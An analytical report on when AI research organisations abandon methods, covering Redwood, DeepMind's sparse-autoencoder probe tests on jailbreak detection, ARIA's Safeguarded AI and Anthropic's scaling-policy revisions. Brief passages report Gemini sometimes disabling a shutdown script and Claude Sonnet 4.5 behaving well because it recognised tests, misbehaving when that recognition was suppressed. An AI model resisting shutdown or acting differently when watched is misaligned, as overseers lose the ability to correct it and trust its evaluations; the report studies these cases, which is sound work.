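Redwood moved on from adversarial training without ever obtaining a negative result. In September 2022 it still considered the method one of the most promising approaches to high-stakes safety. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recount Redwood's changes of direction in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026). Greenblatt had worked on the theory of a "relaxed" version, in which an attacker could describe a dangerous kind of situation without producing an exact input. He says it "didn't go anywhere". Redwood then put more effort into interpretability, the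 study of what happens inside a model, but largely abandoned that too when its own measurements showed that its explanations captured much less than it had thought. Next it turned to AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a system that is working against its operators.

Redwood found it easier to give up methods than to report on them. Greenblatt never published most of his interpretability research. One unpublished project was a detailed attempt to explain how small models choose between "is" and "was", which he found to depend on a mess of overlapping rules. Other researchers waited years for even an informal account of why he had become pessimistic. Shlegeris and Greenblatt did change how they ran later projects, trying the simplest method first and comparing everything else with it.

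## Google DeepMind: testing sparse autoencoders against a simpler technique

In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a negative result about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it had spent much of the previous year studying. Researchers use SAEs to look for human concepts inside a language model. The team compared them with a much simpler technique on a practical task, and the simpler one performed better. Redwood's failure had left it unclear whether the method or the execution was at fault. DeepMind's test left much less doubt on that question, and the team then stopped prioritising SAE research.

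### What the two techniques do

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers want to identify the model's concepts from these numbers, but a single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts than numbers to store them in, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many numbers. This works because any one sentence involves only a few concepts.

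An SAE is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the list of activations *x* into a much longer list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. In one common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises large or numerous active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Researchers find out afterwards what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or by asking another language model what those texts have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a defence of SAEs, give examples that include the Byzantine Empire, the symptoms of meningitis and criticism of Congress for doing nothing.

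To build a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as harmfulness. The researcher then collects examples labelled harmful or harmless and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

### Why the method went so long without a verdict

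Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with an SAE's features, so researchers relied on substitutes. They mainly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations with a given number of features and how easily another model could describe those features. A team could improve these scores for months without learning whether SAEs were useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team he leads at DeepMind, Nanda (2025) said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

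Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) later showed that such scores could reveal little. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well for interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs from trained networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got round the missing list of true concepts by making artificial activations out of 3,200 features that they had chosen themselves. In their more realistic setting, four SAE designs all rebuilt the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models while holding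 part of each SAE at, or close to, random values:

| Score | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing what the model knows | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results leave room for SAEs to learn something, because one of the partly random versions let each feature's direction move by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compared SAEs from a trained and a random version of one small model. Those from the trained version did much better on most measures that use labelled data, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The scores that researchers had worked hardest to improve were therefore poor evidence that an SAE had found what they wanted.

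### The March 2025 test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran the DeepMind test, reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something useful possible. They wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability and might give SAEs an advantage. They chose recognising harmful requests to a chatbot, including those containing a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to ignore its safety training.

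The Google DeepMind team expected probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to outperform ordinary "dense" probes on unfamiliar data. A dense probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter, such as danger or violence, and should keep working when the accidental patterns disappear.

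The team used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters. It took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and added four jailbreaks to make some of the harmful requests harder to recognise. It also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples, which differed in kind from the training data, formed the out-of-distribution set. They came from other sources and included two jailbreaks that the probes had not been trained on.

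The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Dense probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set well. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on validation, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

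The team then looked for a flaw in its own SAEs. It had trained them on ordinary text rather than the model's conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained dense probes on the original SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored less than 0.001 lower than probes on the real activations in training, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests. The SAEs had apparently discarded some of the information the task needed.

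### How much the test could show

This was a negative result for the SAEs of early 2025 on this task. The dense probe was the positive control that Redwood had lacked. Its near-perfect score showed that the activations contained the information and that the data and code worked. The team had also fine-tuned the SAEs, which tested the most obvious alternative explanation for their poor performance.

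The baseline, a dense probe, was so good, however, that no SAE could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. A near tie would have encouraged the team if the SAE probe had worked differently, but only a harder task could have shown a real advantage. SAEs had also helped the baseline win. Early in the project, the team noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated the two groups did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably improved the dense probe's score on unfamiliar data.

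Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAEs had done worse. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, so even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly, which better training might fix. The team became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data. The result was a good reason not to use these SAEs for this job, but a much weaker reason to give up on SAEs altogether.

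### Why the team needed other people's results

The team called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It changed course because other researchers had found similar failures on other tasks. Farrell and colleagues had found SAEs worse than simpler techniques at removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model. Wu and colleagues had found that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than using an SAE to steer it towards that concept.

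*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough of these studies, trained probes on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting basketball players' names to recognising front-page headlines. It also made the tasks harder by supplying very few examples, making one class rare, corrupting the labels or changing the kind of text. Baselines performed worse under these conditions, so SAEs had more room to outperform them.

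In most of the comparisons, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods on each dataset and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether the practitioner's test scores improved. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Under harder conditions, the practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets and still gained nothing. When the kind of text changed, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

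In a blog post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and had several times thought they had found an advantage. For example, SAE probes beat the baseline on only 2.2% of datasets when every probe used just the last word or word fragment of a text. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used the whole text, but fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the baseline the whole text too. People who like a method have little reason to improve its rival, so an organisation that runs a baseline test should give the job of tuning the baseline to somebody who expects it to win.

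Some invented numbers show why one failure was not enough for DeepMind but several were. Suppose a tool that will transform interpretability still loses to baselines on 60% of tasks, because not every task suits it, while a tool that is merely handy loses on 95%. A team that thinks the two equally likely should, after one loss, put the probability of "merely handy" at

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

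After four independent losses, the probability is

0.95⁴ ÷ (0.95⁴ + 0.60⁴) ≈ 86%.

The results were not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind test and the 113-dataset study, which began in Nanda's section of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Both studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that DeepMind had trained, so a fault in those SAEs could have affected both. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another source. If the 113-dataset study added no new evidence, the 86% would fall to 80%. The calculation also leaves out a few successes, though Smith and colleagues thought most of those came from niche or contrived tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find good examples of them beating a baseline.

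### What made it easier to stop

The team stopped prioritising research on understanding and improving SAEs but kept them as one tool among several. It said it might return to this research if somebody made progress on the main faults of SAEs. It also speculated that the field as a whole had invested too much in them.

The team had other work to move to, including studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. Google paid its salaries, and it did not depend on a funder that had paid for SAEs in particular. The winning baseline was also useful, so the team could report a cheap way to monitor chatbots along with the negative result. Reporting took less effort than usual because the team published the work as informal notes, which it did not think would make a good paper. The TESS researchers who never wrote up their null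 results might have managed to publish similar notes.

The team still had a good deal to lose, because its members had designed new kinds of SAE and released Gemma Scope for others to use. But they seem to have defined the team by its goal of making the arrival of AGI go well. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, they said their new approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings. They also said they did not much care what anyone called the team. Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, also told the interviewer Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

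Google DeepMind was right to keep testing probes after they replaced sparse autoencoders, because probes were less reliable than their score of 0.999 suggested. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could detect requests to Google's own chatbot for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. New designs largely fixed this, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probes. Even so, the best probes did about as well as asking a Gemini model to check every request, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now uses probes in Gemini.

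### Looking for concepts nobody has thought of

In a paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think people have drawn too broad a conclusion from them. In all the failed tests, researchers named a concept in advance and used the SAE to detect, strengthen or remove it. A probe should do better at detection because it uses the original activations, while the SAE's version has lost some of the information. SAEs have done better when researchers did not know in advance which concept they were looking for. For example, researchers have used them to study what makes people click on a news headline and what a model is planning after writing the first line of a poem.

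DeepMind's experience fits this distinction. The SAEs did worse than the simpler technique at recognising harmful requests, but they revealed the question marks that nobody had thought to look for. Nanda now calls SAEs "actually pretty great" for producing unexpected hypotheses. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fits the distinction. The model had behaved perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, largely because it could tell that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers knew which concept they wanted to suppress, and SAEs did no better than a pattern found by comparing the activations from a single pair of prompts. When the researchers subtracted that pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

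This argument calls for caution because Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the failures, and Movva was the lead author of one of the two main successes they describe. SAEs also need to be compared with other methods of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could expose the same dataset flaws as SAEs, although SAEs made the flaws much easier to see. The argument would be stronger if its supporters named discovery tasks in advance and SAEs then beat the best alternative on them.

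Several groups, including DeepMind, have kept investing in SAEs, largely for this kind of exploration. DeepMind released a larger collection in December 2025, while repeating in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work by others who use SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. They acknowledge that training a good collection still takes more resources than training probes. The release is consistent with the decision to keep SAEs as a tool, but it is in some tension with the team's view that the field had overinvested in them, since free SAEs encourage people to use them more.

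Anthropic's interpretability researchers were still developing new versions of SAEs in June 2026, and *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where researchers can browse more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2, belongs to an organisation that also maintains a software library for training SAEs. That organisation would find it much harder than DeepMind to conclude that SAEs were not worth using.

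### Two-week limits

In its December 2025 post, the team said it had made "significant tactical errors" by judging SAEs for so long on how well they rebuilt activations. It now wants every project to have a proxy task, a measurable test on present-day models that stands in for the real goal. Focused projects start with a proxy task, while exploratory projects may start from curiosity but have a time limit, after which the researchers must look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real.

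The team aims for two weeks. If the researchers have no such task by then, it recommends that they drop the idea or set one final time limit. It also suggests that they discuss the decision with somebody outside the project. This stopping condition has a date, but it is fairly weak because the outsider only gives advice and the team admits that the right length varies.

Researchers are also supposed to try the simplest methods first. When Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by being told both to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown. After the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation without looking inside the model. By 2026 the team was working on questions such as which stage of training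 gives Gemini its safety-relevant properties, according to summaries posted by Engels, who had joined DeepMind after the 113-dataset study.

Short time limits may end good projects too early. Some readers of the December post objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and the team conceded that this might be true. Its own post describes a counterexample from Anthropic, where a group under Jack Lindsey relies much less on measurable tasks during research. In one project, the group spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and eventually found a pattern of activations that might help make models resist jailbreaks. DeepMind's researchers attribute such successes to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubt that most other groups have either.

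## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a public funder cancels part of its own programme

In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled an £18 million research project before choosing anyone to do the work. The project was the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA cancelled it because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that the agency expected to get much the same capabilities without paying for them. It had no test results to base this decision on, unlike Google DeepMind's team, which had turned away from sparse autoencoders after they did badly in tests.

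### Guarantees in place of tests

The UK Parliament created ARIA. *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (The Next Web, 2024) likened it to DARPA, the American defence research agency. ARIA puts a director in charge of each programme, with the power to choose and steer its projects. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, was the first director of Safeguarded AI.

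Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, started from the problem that testers who find no dangerous behaviour still know little about the questions they didn't ask. Dalrymple wanted a statement about every starting condition *C* in a large, even infinite, set *I*:

for all *C* in *I*, the probability of harm given *C* is at most *p*.

To get one, experts working with AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid, and define harm within it. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the system must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been safe had it done nothing. A powerful AI would then train a controller for the grid and look for a proof that the controller meets the requirement. A much simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found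 it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world. A lockdown, for example, changes electricity demand, so a correct proof about a grid model that leaves out lockdowns could still mislead the grid's operators.

Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas and gave each a sceptical claim to refute. The tooling teams had to show that people can specify real-world safety formally. The machine-learning team had to show that a system with guarantees could compete with uncertified ones, by training a controller that beat them on performance and resilience, at least in simulation. The applications teams had to get an organisation to use such a system in practice. These were good claims to build a programme around because the sceptics might have been right about any of them.

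### "What if we just stop it right now?"

ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning budget to one non-profit organisation. In April 2025 its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare full bids over three and a half months. ARIA warned that it might "fund zero teams" if none inspired enough confidence. In June it opened the competition for the £18 million to everyone in a second call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025).

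Dalrymple described the cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop would soon arrive "by default". He told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could abandon the process so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

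ARIA published the interview on 28 November, but the June call had set a deadline of 1 October. Unless ARIA had moved the deadline, the decision probably dates from September.

Dalrymple had already lost faith in the project and had the authority to act, but he was going to let the selection process finish. Nothing in the timetable required anyone to ask whether ARIA still needed the work. If he had continued and rejected every bid, outsiders would probably have blamed the bidders, but cancelling the call made the real reason public.

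ARIA also had little to lose by stopping. It had committed at most £1 million to preparing bids, it had no machine-learning staff to dismiss, and Dalrymple's programme kept the £18 million. If the programme had had to return the unspent money, its director would have had more reason to find a winner.

### A new use for the same mathematics

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling teams, more than the £14.2 million it had originally offered for the software platform and its user interfaces. Early in 2026 it also dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems such as energy networks, though it let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director.

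In May 2026 a second thesis, by Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a different route to safety. The programme would build tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct, starting with cybersecurity. The 2024 plan had also been meant to persuade the world to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient.

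Dalrymple's own figures show how much the first plan needed that agreement. He modelled two rivals who each choose between safeguarded AI and mainstream AI. A score of 1 means winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident, and 0 means a catastrophic accident. He assumed a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safeguarded AI. In the case he chose to represent a successful programme, restraint lasts ten years and yields about 17% of the usual economic returns during that time. The expected scores for one rival are:

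| | Other rival picks safeguarded AI | Other rival picks mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Picks safeguarded AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Picks mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each does best by copying the other. If *q* is the chance that the other side picks safeguarded AI, then restraint pays only when

0.66*q* + 0.08(1 − *q*) > 0.51*q* + 0.28(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 57%.

The model is very simple and its inputs are guesses. But with those inputs, a rival who puts the chance of cooperation below 57% should choose mainstream AI even if the guarantees work perfectly.

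ARIA also dropped its assumption that a secure facility would contain the most powerful AI and release only narrow products with guarantees. Its programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI progress was "falsifying the hypothesis" that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper around one AI system offers much less protection if anybody can get a similar system without a gatekeeper.

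### Did ARIA reach a conclusion about the method?

ARIA said that it cancelled the machine-learning work because events had made it unnecessary, and that its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged. An organisation may also stop a project because the method has failed, but ARIA did not give that reason.

The second reason can be a good one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2024 the necessary AI had a 20% chance of existing by the end of 2027 without a dedicated team and a 60% chance with one. Spending the £18 million would then add 40 percentage points. If general progress raises those chances to 80% and 90%, the same money adds only 10 points. This comparison doesn't depend on how likely mathematical guarantees are to work, so ARIA could be right to cancel whether the central idea was good or bad. The cancellation is therefore not evidence about the idea, which no experiment tested.

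Rapid progress made proofs easier to find, but it also improved the uncertified systems that a safeguarded one had to beat, and it left less time to build the gatekeeper and agree on its use. ARIA acknowledged much of this when it changed Safeguarded AI's goals in 2026, but it kept the mathematics and looked for a more promising use for it. MIRI, by contrast, had kept its goal and changed its method. ARIA's choice may well be sensible, since the tools are general and the 2024 thesis already mentioned resilience. But a programme that can always find another use for its method will rarely have to conclude that the method doesn't work.

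Several results would have counted against the 2024 idea. Certified controllers might have performed so much worse than ordinary ones that no operator wanted them. Proofs might have worked for a toy grid but become impossible well before the grid reached the size of a real one. Dalrymple's criteria for applications would have made this limit easy to see, because he wanted problems in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond present methods.

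The most direct evidence against the method would have been a system that caused harm more often than its guarantee allowed. By the rule of three, confirming a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Refuting it can take far fewer, since three or more failures in 3,000 trials would occur by chance less than once in 250 attempts if the guarantee were true. ARIA should count a broken guarantee against the method even if the builders argue that the proof was sound and only the model of the world was wrong, because building adequate models is part of the method.

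ARIA's reason for cancelling was also a testable forecast. It had asked bidders to propose measures of success, score off-the-shelf tools on them, and predict how far general AI progress would raise those scores by the end of 2027. By cancelling before the deadline, ARIA lost the chance to compare a full set of these predictions with its own. It could still choose one of the abandoned tasks, such as proving a safety bound for a simulated grid, and check each year whether ordinary models can do it. Ammann cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, a job that would take people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This supports the forecast about AI in general, but rebuilding software is a different task from modelling a grid and proving it safe.

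The cybersecurity work will test an easier claim, that AI can produce proofs of software security with little enough work to be practical for large systems. An earlier DARPA programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack, even aboard a helicopter with people in it. Success would be valuable but would not show that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a learned controller in the physical world. Failure should at least be easy to detect, because ARIA promises on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that a central team of attackers will test each verified system and that developers will work in eight-week cycles.

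### Milestones that played no part

Dalrymple's thesis set two thresholds for the wider strategy but no dated stopping condition. The strategy had to make superhuman AI safe to use in under 15 years and deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. He did not say when ARIA would check these thresholds or what it would do if the strategy missed them. He expected to change course for the mathematicians as often as monthly, and to judge their success largely by how much they built on one another's work. That is a reasonable way to run theoretical research, but a group can build on its own ideas for years without learning whether they are useful.

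In its February 2025 call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA did set a real decision point for the software teams, a "go/no-go" review after twelve months, and said it would close projects that had no viable way forward. The review would assess how well the platform's developers had worked out what their users needed, and whether the interface designers had produced and tested a few early designs. A team could pass without providing any evidence that the guarantees work. Projects were due to start in June 2025, so the review would fall in mid-2026, long after ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning call.

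Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly ARIA applies its reviews. ARIA's *Funded projects* page labels at least seven of the theory projects "closed", which could mean that they finished as planned or that ARIA ended them. Ammann's thesis lists open questions and includes a promise to keep revising what counts as ambitious, but it names no result that would count as failure. The programme does have a fixed end, in December 2027, which limits how long ARIA can keep funding a mistake.

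The American agencies that ARIA resembles give their managers similar freedom. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe programme directors who design programmes, select projects and actively manage them. At ARPA-E, the energy research agency, staff can abandon a project, cut it back or expand it, according to *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020). Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* adds that a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. Still, a manager who has spent two years defending a project may prefer to extend it. The National Academies' review, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, recommends that the agency communicate better what it has learned from projects that missed their milestones.

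Funders usually use a go/no-go review of this kind to judge whether a team has delivered. ARIA also needed two other reviews, one of whether the work was still worth doing and one of whether the central idea was still sound. The same manager can reasonably conduct the first two, but the third needs someone with less stake in the answer. Drug trials, for example, have independent committees that can recommend stopping. Everyone in Dalrymple's account of the cancellation worked for ARIA, and his successor had helped to build the programme.

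### The cost to applicants

The late cancellation wasted a lot of the bidders' work. ARIA asked for 30 to 50 pages covering the research, the legal structure, security and the governance of a new or affiliated non-profit. Bidders also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders and, ideally, written commitments from the people they hoped to hire. Much of this would have been complete by the time ARIA cancelled.

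ARIA had sensibly paid the first-round teams for their preparation. If five teams shared the £1 million equally, each received £200,000, which gives a rough idea of what a serious bid cost. Teams that entered only the second round had no such grant. Once Dalrymple expected to choose nobody, cancelling was kinder than making them wait for a rejection, but an earlier review would have been better. ARIA could have scheduled one for the day it opened the second call, or offered to reimburse unfunded bidders if it withdrew for reasons unrelated to their proposals.

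ARIA warns applicants to the new cybersecurity call that it may pause it, close it early or make no awards in a given round, but does not say what would lead it to do so.

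## Anthropic and OpenAI: advance commitments inside companies that build the models

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It has since revised that promise eight times, and the current version rarely requires it to pause. Also in 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve alignment, but it dissolved the team responsible after ten months. Both companies could rewrite or drop their commitments, so these cases test whether a stopping condition can work without outside enforcement.

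Anthropic and OpenAI are betting that they can build ever more powerful AI and find ways to keep it safe as they go. This bet is broader than reliance on a single technique, and a company that concluded it could not keep such AI safe would have to give up its main product.

### What Anthropic planned to do if alignment proved impossible

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) considers three possibilities: making advanced AI safe is easy, hard but achievable, or "essentially unsolvable". In the third case, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and would "sound the alarm". If the problem turned out to be nearly that hard, the company might work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime.

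Few organisations describe the failure of their own approach so plainly. Anthropic also said, sensibly, that it would assume it might be in the bad case until it had enough evidence to the contrary. But it named no result that would count as failure, no date for a review and nobody to carry one out. It warned that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, and that an impossible problem might look easy until very powerful systems existed.

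In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the essay, Matuschak objects that it never discusses incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to speed up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still holds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. That decision would fall to people who have built a company on the belief that AI can be made safe.

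### Eight revisions of a promise to pause

Anthropic turned this general promise into rules in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. A scaling policy commits a developer to having certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. If a model required a new level of safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the model until they were.

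The threat of a pause was also meant to make developers hurry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, explains that a company should work urgently on a safeguard if it can't train its next model without it. This seems to have happened with Level 3. Anthropic (2026) reports that the requirement pushed it to develop better filters, and the company put the Level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025.

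Anthropic also reported its own breaches after the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to show the safety margin the policy required. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. It had reasonable grounds, because quarterly deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Still, both changes brought the policy closer to what the company had already done.

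| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests; a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically; new threshold for speeding up AI research | Rushed tests were worse; the early form of self-copying did not need Level 3 safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | More thresholds; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
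| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main threats did not depend on insiders stealing a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Strictest safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry; regular risk reports and public goals | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Readers had found the wording unclear |
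| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given in the change log |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | A better match with the threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see complete risk reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | The threshold was hard to define; a growing company needs more internal secrecy |

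The revisions have mostly increased what Anthropic must report and reduced the situations in which it must stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), now in force, Anthropic must delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

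Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

The burden of proof has also moved. Version 2.0 of the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far from a threshold, whereas the current version treats the threshold for AI research as crossed if Anthropic determines that it has been.

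### A speed-up of 1.97

That threshold matters more than the others because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger before safeguards are ready. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Double the pace means two years' progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind a model normally grew 9-fold each year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

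In the July revision, Anthropic decided not to count cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing, because a steady trend may simply continue. For example, suppose progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5, but AI assistance keeps it at 10. This does not count, even though AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been.

The revision took effect on 8 July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

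Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had given a more reassuring impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

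The public wording matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold of 2. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.1, there would be about a 38% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. A stopping condition should specify in advance what happens in such cases, because a company will often be near a threshold without knowing which side it is on.

The company's public position changed quickly in November. It first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The next day Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold appeared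 to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

On 10 November Anthropic amended its securities filing to say it had determined that it met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amendment as basing this on the company's expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier judgement concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

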